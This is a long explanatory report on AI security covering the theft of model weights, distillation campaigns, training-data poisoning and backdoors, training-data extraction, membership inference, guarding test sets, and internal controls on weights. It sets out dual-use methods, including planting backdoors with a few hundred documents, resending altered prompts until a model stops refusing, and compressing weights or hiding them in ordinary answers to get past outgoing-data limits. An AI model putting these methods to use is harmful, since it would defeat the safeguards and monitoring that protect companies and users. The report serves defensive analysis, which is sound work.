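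The interface gave only the few highest scores, but it also let users raise or lower the score of any fragment they chose. By combining the two features, the researchers could work out the remaining scores. They also found *h* for the larger GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its final layer would cost less than $2,000.

The researchers told the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces. A company can keep both features but stop one from affecting the other. This applies least privilege to a model's outputs, since few users need to see how their own adjustments change the scores.

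The attack recovered only a small part of the model. In Llama 3 70B, whose dimensions are public, the equivalent layer holds about 1.05 billion of the 70 billion weights, or 1.5%. The method works only because nothing complicated happens between the final layer and the scores, so it does not extend to the layers beneath. A competitor might learn roughly how large a model is but could not run it.

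Users can also sometimes get a model to repeat parts of its training data, which is a separate risk.

### Distillation

A more practical way to copy a closed model is distillation, in which the copier sends the model a large number of questions and trains a new model to give similar answers. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. The dispute is over companies that use false accounts to distil a competitor's model, against its terms of use.

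The most valuable outputs include the teacher model's reasoning, because the student model can learn the steps as well as the result. This is why some companies show users only a summary of the reasoning.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges (requests and their answers) with Claude. The same month, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had got around OpenAI's access restrictions to harvest outputs, according to Just Security.

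The campaigns then grew. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, described campaigns by seven Chinese companies and gave totals for five of them:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | More than 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July | 5,380 in one network |
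| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | No figure |
| Zhipu, also called Z.ai | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 273 in one ten-day operation |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | More than 1,500 |

Rate limits alone do not stop distillation. At its peak Alibaba sent nearly 3 million requests a day, but that was fewer than 860 per account, which a programmer with a busy coding agent might also send. The companies bought access through resellers that mix the companies' requests with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved to another. SenseTime got some of its data without using its own accounts, by buying records of other people's conversations with Claude.

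Anthropic counted these exchanges itself, and it competes with the companies it accuses. A 2026 advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, supports the general claim. It names six companies, five of which are also on Anthropic's list, and says they targeted GPT, Gemini and Grok as well as Claude. But Anthropic shares its findings with the authorities, so the advisory may partly rest on the same evidence. One of the advisory's dates also looks wrong, because it lists Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released on 29 September 2025, among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025.

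The totals do not measure how much training data the companies obtained, either. Most of the exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Zhipu over one ten-day period went into cleaning up reasoning the company had already collected.

Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers Claude's answers, apparently without telling them where the answers came from. According to Anthropic, those requests included working passwords and surveillance data. Interface users usually can't check which company receives their requests. Someone who runs the weights on their own hardware can keep requests there, which is a good reason for a hospital or a law firm to want the weights.

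Anthropic now summarises Claude's reasoning, looks for patterns across many accounts, and asks some suspicious users to prove their identity. The US agencies also suggest subtly changing the answers sent to suspected copiers to make the data less useful to them. But if the company wrongly suspects an honest customer, such as a hospital, the customer's staff may get worse answers without knowing it.

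Limiting who can use the interface may work better. Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which are not open to the general public. It may have missed some, but a reseller would find it much harder to hide among a few approved customers than among millions.

### How a distilled copy differs from stolen weights

A thief who takes the weights has the original model, whereas a company that distils that model has a new one that resembles it to some degree.

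| | Stolen weights | Distilled copy |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | The same as the original | Similar on the kinds of task the copier collected, less predictable on others |
| What the copier needs | Hardware to run the model | Also a model to train and the computing power to train it |
| Safeguards | Present until someone removes them | Missing unless the copier adds some |
| Memorised training data | All of it | Mainly what appeared in the answers |
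| What the company might notice | One large transfer | Millions of requests over weeks or months |

Stealing weights is also much faster than distillation. A terabyte of weights takes about two and a quarter hours to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, while Alibaba's distillation campaign went on for months. The slower pace gives a company time to detect distillation and cut it off, although it cannot take back the answers it has already given.

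A distilled copy may also lack abilities that the original's safeguards kept out of its answers. Anthropic reports that Zhipu tried to collect hacking skills from Fable, gave up because of the model's safeguards, and switched to models it thought were less protected. Someone who stole Fable's weights could retrain the model and use those skills directly.

Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, fits this pattern. The US agencies say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train it. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found it significantly weaker at hacking than the newest leading models. The Decoder suggested that distillation may explain the weakness. That is plausible, but the test cannot separate distillation from other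 causes, such as Moonshot having less computing power.

The safeguards do not fully protect against distillation. In Anthropic's experiments, distillation helped a student model gain dangerous abilities in biology and hacking even when the collected answers contained little about either subject. General reasoning carries over from one field to another, so a company cannot make distillation safe just by blocking questions about weapons.

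### Do open-weight models make withholding pointless?

Keeping a model's weights secret seems to protect very little if anyone can download another model that is nearly as good. This objection became much stronger in July 2026. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). Moonshot had announced it would publish Kimi K3's weights later that month.

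Existing open-weight models can also do serious harm. In October, Epoch AI, a research institute, reported that Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.3 could turn fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. Each attack cost roughly $1,000. Withholding a stronger model's weights does not prevent those attacks.

How much protection withholding weights still gives depends on what closed models can do that open-weight models cannot. Researchers usually express this gap as a delay, meaning how long ago the best closed model reached an open-weight model's score. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several such estimates, including one for hacking, which Barry explains in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports another from the US testing centre.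 The newest is in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, which the AI researcher Raschka (2026) published on 3 December.

| Date | Source | What it covers | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General ability | About 3 months |
| April 2026 | CAISI, reported by Digital Watch | General ability of DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
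| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | Hacking ability of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Test scores | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro; 177 days for Amazon Ergo |

The best current estimate is therefore that the strongest open-weight model is about three months behind the best closed models overall, and probably six or seven months behind in hacking. These figures are imprecise. In May, Epoch AI gave Kimi K2.6 a score of 151.6 on its index of general ability, with an uncertainty range of 148 to 159. That range includes the central scores of both GPT-5, from August 2025, and GPT-5.5, from April 2026.

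Test scores may also overstate how capable open-weight models are. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi thought that Kimi K3 did better on benchmarks than in practical use and guessed that it was six months behind overall. Hacking tests support some of this caution. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out in June 2026, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

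A delay of a few months is useful if defenders use it to prepare. AISI describes it as time for people who defend computer systems to find and repair weaknesses with the best closed models, before attackers have an equally good model without safeguards. The same number of months can matter more when progress is faster. Epoch AI's average gap of four months in May corresponded to 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

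If open-weight models catch up with an AI company's model in six months, withholding its weights does little to prevent misuse after that. The company may still have other reasons to keep the weights secret, such as protecting its investment or the personal data that the model has memorised.

Most organisations outside the leading AI companies have more specific reasons for withholding weights, and the gap hardly affects them. A bank's fraud detector is valuable to criminals because it checks that bank's payments. A stronger model on a public website would not help them find out which payments the detector lets through.

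The objection also assumes that the open-weight models developed independently of the closed ones. If the US agencies are right that distillation is central to how the Chinese companies build their models, the gap is small partly because those companies could copy closed models through their interfaces. Publishing the weights would help them further, since they could retrain the originals instead of collecting answers through thousands of false accounts.

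## Why restrict the training data too?

Anyone who can read an AI company's training data can see personal records, other organisations' confidential material and the company's trade secrets, and what they learn can help an attacker. Someone who can change the data can plant a hidden behaviour in the model, sometimes with only a few hundred documents. Restricting access does not remove either risk, because a trained model can repeat parts of its training data, and much of that data comes from websites that outsiders can edit.

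### What a reader could learn

Training data may contain the same patient letters or card payments as test data, often in larger amounts. Companies often don't anonymise it where doing so would destroy the patterns the model has to learn. Training data may also contain material that belongs to someone else. If a newspaper licenses its archive for training only, an engineer who copies it for another purpose may put the company in breach of contract.

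How a company selects its training data is valuable in itself. Two companies can start from the same web pages and end up with different models because they kept different pages and mixed them in different proportions. For this reason, the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) lets companies keep the exact mix secret, though it requires them to describe their training data publicly.

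An attacker who knows the training data also knows where and when to plant text. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text as it appears in training data. The attacker would edit pages shortly before the snapshot that AI companies download is taken, so that volunteers have no time to undo the edits.

### How few documents can poison a model

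Planting examples to alter a model's behaviour is called data poisoning. Google's *Secure AI Development Primer* distinguishes two forms. In direct poisoning, the attacker changes the company's own dataset, as when an employee who labels images for an abuse detector deliberately mislabels some. In indirect poisoning, the attacker changes data at its source before the company collects it. Access controls help against direct poisoning, but an indirect attacker needs no access to the company.

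An attacker who poisons training data often wants to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Researchers used to assume that this required poisoning a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which would make large models hard to poison because they train on so much text.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, found otherwise. The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, using about 20 tokens (word fragments) of text per weight. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document contained a snippet of ordinary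 text, a trigger phrase and a run of gibberish. The researchers repeated every set-up three times, for 72 models in all.

With 250 planted documents in the training data, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it. The attack failed with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. If the attack had required 0.1% of that data, the attacker would have had to plant about 155,000 documents of the same length.

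However, producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to learn. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous backdoor through the whole training process in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models of up to 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that issue commands on a computer. The most effective poison looked like ordinary technical notes but linked file paths containing the word "anthropic" to a command that downloads and runs the attacker's program.

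For 92.7% of requests that mentioned such a path, the agent using the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts. The success rate per attempt could have been as low as 8%, but an agent in daily use makes many attempts. For the smallest model, the rate over 32 attempts was only 13.1%, which suggests that the much larger models companies sell could be more vulnerable.

This attack used about 100 million poisoned tokens, some 240 times as many as the 250 documents contained. It still sometimes worked on the largest model with a two-hundredth of that amount. So 250 documents is not a general threshold. *SilentCall* (2026) reached a similar conclusion after retraining a 4-billion-weight model 161 times to plant a backdoor in how it uses software tools. The backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, but often did with about 1,000 or more. As in the 2025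 study, success depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data.

One insider could plant this many examples. A contractor who writes 200 training examples a day could plant 750 in four days. A company can make this harder by letting contractors add examples only to a holding area and having someone else move them into the dataset.

Checking each batch of training data separately can still miss poisoned data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the lists, and it never answered in German. When they added 100,000 clean lists written for other users and trained on the mixture, the model answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned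 Michael, and never otherwise.

According to the researchers, the model cannot separate the name from the task using the poisoned lists alone, since the two always appear together. Clean lists without the name supply the contrast. The effect also appeared in experiments on other behaviours, including mild misconduct, though only in small models.

Least privilege makes this harder to detect, because if every reviewer may open only one batch, nobody can test the combination that does the harm. At least one person or service identity needs to read the whole mixture and train a trial model on it. Even that may fail if the tester does not know the trigger. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on standard tests of ability.

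A company should also record who added or changed each part of the data, as Google recommends, so that it can find the affected models if a contributor turns out to be dishonest. NIST's January 2026 outline of AI controls lists records of origin and restrictions on making changes among its possible additions. Programs need limits too, because a training job has to read its data but seldom has to write to it, and one with write access could corrupt the data for later models without anyone noticing.

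### What the model gives away

Someone who cannot open the dataset may still learn about it from the model. Three terms describe how:

- **Memorisation** means that a model's weights encode particular examples from its training data.
- **Training-data extraction** means getting the model to reproduce those examples word for word, or nearly so.
- **Membership inference**, as with synthetic data, means testing whether a particular record was in the training data.

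Researchers usually measure memorisation by giving a model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage and checking whether it produces the other 50 exactly. Some models have memorised far longer passages. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) describes how researchers got Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to reproduce entire books, nearly word for word, from a short opening passage. Because they had the weights, they could control how the model picked each word, and no company's filter could block the output.

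In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried the same thing through the interfaces of four commercial models. They gave each model the opening of a book and told it to continue the text exactly. If a model refused, they resent the instruction with random changes, such as swapped letters and odd capitals, until one version worked. Then they kept asking for more. The table shows their best results for the first Harry Potter book, counting only long passages that nearly matched the original.

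| Model | Share of the book recovered | Altered prompts needed to get started |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 258 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | None |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | None |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 5,179 |

Most of the experiments recovered 10% of a book or less, and they mainly used books that Llama was known to have memorised. All four models are now old, though the method still worked on some of the systems three months after the researchers warned the companies.

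The results are weak evidence about private records. A bestseller is copied and quoted all over the web, whereas a patient's letter may appear in the training data only once. The attackers also had the book's first lines. Someone trying to extract the letter would have to guess how it begins, which is hard for a personal letter but easy for a standard form.

Membership inference reveals less than extraction because it tries to determine only whether someone's record was in the training data. It can still expose that person if everyone in the data has the same private trait, such as a diagnosis.

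Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested one of the strongest methods on models of up to 1 billion weights. It works in three steps:

1. The attacker trains many reference models on random halves of a large pool of text, so that some have seen the record and others have not.
2. The attacker measures each model's loss on the record, meaning how badly the model predicts its words.
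3. The attacker measures the target model's loss, *ℓ*, and compares how likely that value is in each group.

The comparison is a ratio:

p(ℓ | record in the data) / p(ℓ | record not in the data)

A high ratio suggests that the record was in the target model's training data. Researchers score such attacks by the chance that a random record from the training data gets a higher value than a random record from outside it. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. With 128 reference models, the attack scored at most 0.70 on models trained in the usual way, and only 0.55 on the largest.

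The attacker in this experiment had a lot of help, including the target's design and text from the same pool as its training data. This is another reason to keep the data from outsiders, because reference models trained without similar text are a poor guide. Repetition also helped the attacker. The score rose from 0.62 to 0.74 when one model was trained twice on half the data instead of once on all of it. A hospital that retrains a model with several passes over a few thousand letters may therefore face a higher risk than these averages suggest.

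Attacks that need less computing power do worse. *CheckMIABench* (2026) tested several on Pythia, a family of open models, and none did significantly better than chance at any size from 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. Some higher scores in other studies are misleading. In *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Audio Language Models* (2026), an attack scored 0.94 on one set of speech recordings, but a method that never used the model scored 0.998, because the recordings in the training data sounded different from those outside it.

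Extraction works through an ordinary interface, as the book experiments showed, although an attacker with the weights faces no filters, rate limits or closed accounts. The strong form of membership inference needs the model's loss on a chosen text, which anyone with the weights can calculate but an interface that returns only words does not reveal. Weaker forms can work from the words alone, and an attack in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Video Large Language Models* (2026) scored 0.68 that way. An attacker can poison a model without the weights or the interface by getting text into its training data, but benefiting from this requires some access to the finished model or a trigger that users will supply themselves.

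Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily they could extract an example and how easily they could tell that it was in the training data. A company therefore cannot use one test as a substitute for the other.

### Why test sets need guarding

A test measures a model's ability only if the model has not seen the answers. Developers normally set aside a random part of their data, train the model on the rest, and then test it on the part they set aside to see how it handles new cases. If the test questions get into the training data, the model can score well by remembering the answers.

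Suppose a test has 500 questions and a model can really solve 60% of such questions. If it has memorised the answers to 100 of them, it gets those right along with 60% of the other 400, for a total of 340, or 68%. A competing model that can really solve 65% will look worse, and a customer who trusts the scores will buy the weaker model.

This can happen without dishonesty. Someone posts a published test on a website, and a crawler (a program that collects web pages) picks it up with everything else. A test can also leak through its scores. If a team tries 20 equally good versions of the 60% model on the same 500 questions and keeps the best, that version will score about 64% on average by luck alone, if the versions make independent mistakes.

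The remedy is to let developers practise on one set of questions while somebody else holds the final set. That person runs the finished model, returns only the score, and limits how often a team may try. Preventing a leak is much better than looking for one afterwards, because finding out whether a model trained on a given question is a membership inference problem, and the low-compute methods for that barely work.

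### The case for disclosure

Secrecy about training data makes it harder for authors to find out whether a company used their work, for researchers to check one another's results, and for regulators to tell whether the company obeyed the law.

In the first copyright case on generative AI to reach the EU's highest court, the publisher Like Company sued Google over its Gemini chatbot. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, advised the court in November that nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained its models on the publisher's articles, so the questions about training were hypothetical. But a publisher can hardly prove that its articles were in the training data when only Google can look. Extracting text from a model can supply evidence. Ahmed and colleagues point out that in two American cases, the judges noted that the plaintiffs had no compelling proof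 that the models could reproduce their books.

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act is a compromise. Every company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, including an open-weight model, must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content. The European Commission's template asks for:

- the types of data and their approximate amounts;
- the main public datasets;
- the names of the company's crawlers and the period in which they collected data;
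- the top 10% of the internet domains scraped, by amount of content (less for small companies);
- whether the company trained on its users' data;
- the steps it took on copyright and illegal content.

Companies don't have to list individual works, and they can say little about licensed data because its owners already know about it. The Commission recommends but does not require that companies tell rights holders, on request, whether they scraped a particular site whose domain is missing from the list. This fits least privilege well, because each author learns about their own work and a competitor learns almost nothing.

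The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and companies have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones. The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

The approach of enforcement got more companies to publish summaries of their training data, but the summaries lack detail. Earlier, Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* had found none from OpenAI, Google or xAI. All three had published at least one by 7 August, when AIAL, a Dublin research group, released *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). The group mostly gave the summaries a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. None named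 the websites the company had crawled, although the template calls for them.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It asked more than 30 companies, including some that had not published a summary, how they comply with copyright rules (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). A company that keeps ignoring such requests can be fined.

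Critics think the template requires too little disclosure. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* objects that the Commission settled for broad ranges for the size and composition of datasets instead of the exact figures the group had proposed. California's AB 2013 also requires only high-level summaries, according to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026).

Full openness lets researchers do much more. In 2020 EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released the Pile, about 800 gigabytes of text that anyone could download. It later trained the Pythia models on the Pile and published their code and checkpoints. Souly and colleagues could therefore resume training a Pythia model from a halfway point and add poisoned data, without paying to train a new model from scratch. Because the order of Pythia's training data was known, *CheckMIABench* could compare passages used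 before a given checkpoint with passages used only later. This comparison avoids the error in the speech study and would be impossible with a secret dataset.

The Pile also shows a risk of openness. It included Books3, nearly 200,000 books, many of them under copyright. The site that hosted Books3 took it down in 2023 after a complaint, but people who had already downloaded it kept their copies. Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026) asks the EU for a clear right to share the datasets used in research, so that others can reproduce the results. Reproducibility is a good reason to share text that researchers may lawfully copy, but not to share patient letters. A company can name the source of those letters and describe their contents without letting outsiders read any of them.

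## How do AI companies limit access to weights inside the company?

AI companies keep weights encrypted on a small number of servers, require a second person to approve access, and let most staff run a model without being able to copy it. Anthropic has also begun to limit how much data can leave those servers, which would slow down anyone who had broken in. These measures should stop most criminals but probably not the most capable intelligence agencies. The public knows about these measures mainly from the companies' own statements.

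### Five levels of security

Most work on the subject uses terms from *Securing AI Model Weights*, for which RAND (2024), an American research organisation, interviewed more than 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. It listed 38 ways to steal weights and sorted them into nine groups:

- running unauthorised code, usually through a flaw in the company's software;
- using stolen or guessed passwords;
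- breaking the access control system itself;
- going around it, for instance by finding a less protected copy;
- attacks specific to AI, such as distillation or tampering with machine-learning software;
- eavesdropping, or reaching networks that have no outside connection;
- getting into the building;
- attacking a supplier;
- bribing, threatening or planting an employee.

Strong defences against one kind of attack do not make up for weak defences against another. A company with excellent software security can still lose its weights to a bribed engineer, who may not know who is paying. An intelligence agency can pose as a group that shares the engineer's views, and might tell someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast that a copy of the weights would help to slow AI development.

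RAND then defined five security levels by the attackers each should usually stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encryption, and a log of who opened the weights |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights on servers only, never on laptops; physical security keys for staff |
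| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Few copies; interfaces that make copying hard; approval by several people |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data; hardware that protects weights in use |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete isolation from other networks, except for weights in special tamperproof devices |

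SL3 is the first level that requires defences against insiders, so a company at SL2 may be well protected against hackers but hardly at all against its own engineers. SL3 also requires two independent layers of defence, SL4 four and SL5 eight, and each layer should hold even if all the others fail. Several layers are needed because a state may know of several software flaws that nobody else has found.

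The levels are based on expert judgement, and the experts agreed much more about the lower ones. At the highest levels, some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the RAND report's first author, warns that AI models will increasingly help attackers with few resources. A company that met SL3 in 2024 could therefore fall below it without weakening any of its defences.

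### Few copies and few people

Encrypting stored weights helps only if the company also protects the key. At SL2, the company keeps its keys in a dedicated management system, but researchers may still copy the weights to other company servers. At SL3, the weights stay in a few centrally managed places, and anyone who wants to make another full copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the head of security. Without this restriction, a thief could steal a less protected copy that a researcher had left on a test server.

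Some companies also put a decoy on a server, such as a fake weights file that no employee has any reason to open. If someone opens it, the security team gets an alert. Many of the experts doubted that decoys work.

RAND also suggests limiting the number of people with access. At SL3, up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights if the system limits what they can take out. Up to 50 may work on the weights directly in an isolated room, and up to 20 may make copies. If each account has a 1% chance of being compromised in a year, as in the earlier invented example, the chance that at least one is compromised is about 63% for 100 people, 39% for 50 and 18% for 20. The largest group is acceptable only because an attacker using one of its accounts could not take much out.

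The experts disagreed sharply over these numbers. Some thought weights could not be secure unless a company cut the number of people with access to the low tens, while others thought such a cut was unnecessary or impossible.

Two-person approval reduces the risk from the accounts that remain. At Anthropic, an employee who needs access to weights goes through four steps:

1. The employee logs in with a physical security key.
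2. The employee gives a reason.
3. A second person authorises the request when it is made.
4. The permission expires automatically after a limited time.

A thief with one stolen account can't complete the third step, but two dishonest employees or a hacker who controls two laptops can. RAND's SL4 partly addresses this by requiring changes to the code that protects the weights to wait at least 24 hours. Without the delay, a hacker could propose a change from one laptop and approve it from another overnight, before anyone else saw it.

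The rule also fails if people can get around it. A system may have an emergency command that skips approval, or it may let engineers open the files without using the approval tool. In 2025 Anthropic listed reducing "exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its next steps, which implies that some existed.

### Running a model without being able to copy it

Most staff need a model's answers but not its weights, so a company can give them an internal interface much like the one its customers use. Researchers who retrain models need more access, and RAND suggests giving them functions that run the model forwards and pass gradients backwards without returning the weights.

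Harmless-looking functions can leak the weights. If a function returns any single weight a researcher asks for, a program can call it a million times a second and collect a trillion weights in under 12 days. A function that lets researchers choose their own loss, the score that training tries to reduce, can also leak them. A dishonest researcher can define the loss as the value of weight number 1, read the result, and move on to weight number 2.

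Some research doesn't fit into a fixed set of functions. The company can let these researchers run any code while limiting how much data they take out. It can also give them a room where the computers have no outside connections and nobody may bring in a phone or memory stick, so they can take out only what they remember or write down. Such rooms are expensive, and a company with hundreds of researchers would need many of them.

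### Hardware that protects weights in use

Encryption in storage does not protect weights while a model is running, because the chips need them in readable form. An intruder who controls the server then may be able to read them from its memory. *Confidential computing* addresses this by keeping the weights encrypted until they reach a protected area inside the chip that even the server's administrator cannot see into. This area decrypts the weights, runs the model and outputs only the answer.

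According to RAND, this works only if the protected area resists physical attack, holds the only key, and runs only approved code that cannot output the weights. The experts overwhelmingly supported the technology in 2024, although it was not ready for everyday use on AI chips.

Hardware security features still had gaps in 2026. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) points out that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on the server's main processor to isolate their memory and check their code. Commercial products are not guaranteed to withstand physical attacks. An attacker may also be able to get data out by combining several permitted operations that are each harmless alone. Chip makers need years to add security features, so an AI company has to ask for them while the chip is still being designed.

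The same technology can protect weights on a customer's hardware. In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for deciding when a customer's machine may decrypt a model. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, describes how it works:

1. The customer's machine asks a key broker, the program that guards the key, for a challenge that it can use only once.
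2. The machine's processor, and its AI chip if the rules require it, return signed evidence of what hardware and software they are running, tied to that challenge.
3. The broker checks that the signatures are valid, recent and not revoked, and that the evidence meets the model maker's conditions.
4. If everything matches, the broker sends the key in a form that only that machine can open. Otherwise it sends nothing.

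The single-use challenge stops a customer from recording an approved machine's evidence and replaying it from another machine. The model maker can also withdraw access.

OPAQUE says it ran this exchange on an NVIDIA H100 chip and on AMD and Intel servers at two cloud companies. The public demonstration shows much less, because it runs the broker and the customer's machine as one ordinary program, with made-up hardware evidence and a placeholder key. Its 91 passing checks cover only the protocol's logic and do not verify the AI chip's signatures. Before relying on the standard, a company would have to test it on the machines it planned to use.

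Even on real hardware, the broker cannot distinguish a genuine chip's valid signature from one made by an attacker who has extracted the chip's signing key. Researchers have carried out physical attacks of this kind on confidential computing chips. The standard would probably stop a customer's employee from copying the model to an unapproved server, because the copy would stay encrypted. It offers less protection against a customer that has the chips in its own building and is willing to take them apart.

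### Limits on outgoing data

Weights are far larger than most secrets, which gives a company a way to slow down a thief who has beaten every other defence. A terabyte of weights takes about 2.2 hours to copy at 1 gigabit per second, as mentioned earlier, but a slower connection stretches this to days or years. At 100 kilobits per second, a trillion weights of one byte each take

8 × 10^12 bits ÷ 10^5 bits per second = 8 × 10^7 seconds, or about 2.5 years

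At 10 megabits per second, the same copy takes about 9 days. A company can build this limit into the hardware, for example with a cable that cannot carry data any faster, so that a software flaw cannot remove it.

A thief can shorten these times by compressing the weights. Companies already compress models to run them more cheaply, but the compressed model must still run quickly. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) dropped that requirement, because a thief can rebuild the weights after the theft and retrain the model to recover what it lost. Their method replaces small groups of weights with the closest match from a short list of patterns, then does the same to the remaining errors.

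On a model with 1.5 billion weights, the method needed 1.15 bits per weight instead of the original 16. After repair, the model's accuracy on a broad test of knowledge was 1.6% lower than before. The repair used about a billion tokens of text, compared with 7 trillion in the original training. The table shows what compression would do to a trillion-weight model.

| Speed of connection | 8 bits per weight | 1 bit per weight | 0.1 bits per weight |
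|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 17 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days | 28 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 100 kilobits per second | 2.5 years | 116 days | 12 days |

The last column is speculative. Brown and colleagues found that the weights of Llama 3 70B stayed close to the originals at 0.1 bits each, and inferred that a thief might be able to compress the model that far. A model with 7 billion weights also did less well in their tests. At 1.5 bits per weight, it scored 48.5% on the knowledge test, compared with about 70% for the original model and 25% for guessing. They had repaired it with far less text, so a thief who used more might do better.

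A thief can also copy the weights faster by using several connections at once. If a company limits each account to 100 kilobits per second, a thief with 100 accounts gets 10 megabits per second and needs 9 days instead of 2.5 years. The limit therefore has to apply to the total data leaving the servers. RAND gives the example of a research system with at most 50 accounts, each limited to 1 gigabyte a month. A thief who controlled all 50 would need 20 months to copy a terabyte, but only two and a half months if the weights were compressed to one bit each. RAND told companies to assume that a thief could shrink the weights at least tenfold, but that margin may already be too small for 16-bit weights.

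### Hiding weights in ordinary answers

If the company inspects all outgoing traffic, a thief inside the server can hide pieces of the weights in the model's answers to accounts the thief controls. Brown and colleagues estimate the number of days this takes as

T = M ÷ (c × E × N × s)

Here *M* is the size of the model in bits and *c* is how many times smaller compression makes it. *E* is the number of bits each account receives per day, *N* is the number of accounts, and *s* is the share of each answer that can carry hidden data. If the company has a chance *p* of noticing the theft on any given day, the thief succeeds with probability

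(1 − p)^T

Suppose a thief has 10,000 accounts, each of which receives 15 megabytes of text, pictures and speech a day, and can hide data in 1% of it. The thief can then steal 1.5 gigabytes a day. Stealing a terabyte of weights takes 667 days, and if the company has a 1% chance of noticing each day, the thief has about a 0.1% chance of finishing. If the thief first compresses the weights eightfold, the theft takes 83 days and the chance of success rises to 43%. These inputs are invented, but a modest improvement in compression can matter this much because it leaves the company fewer days in which to notice the theft.

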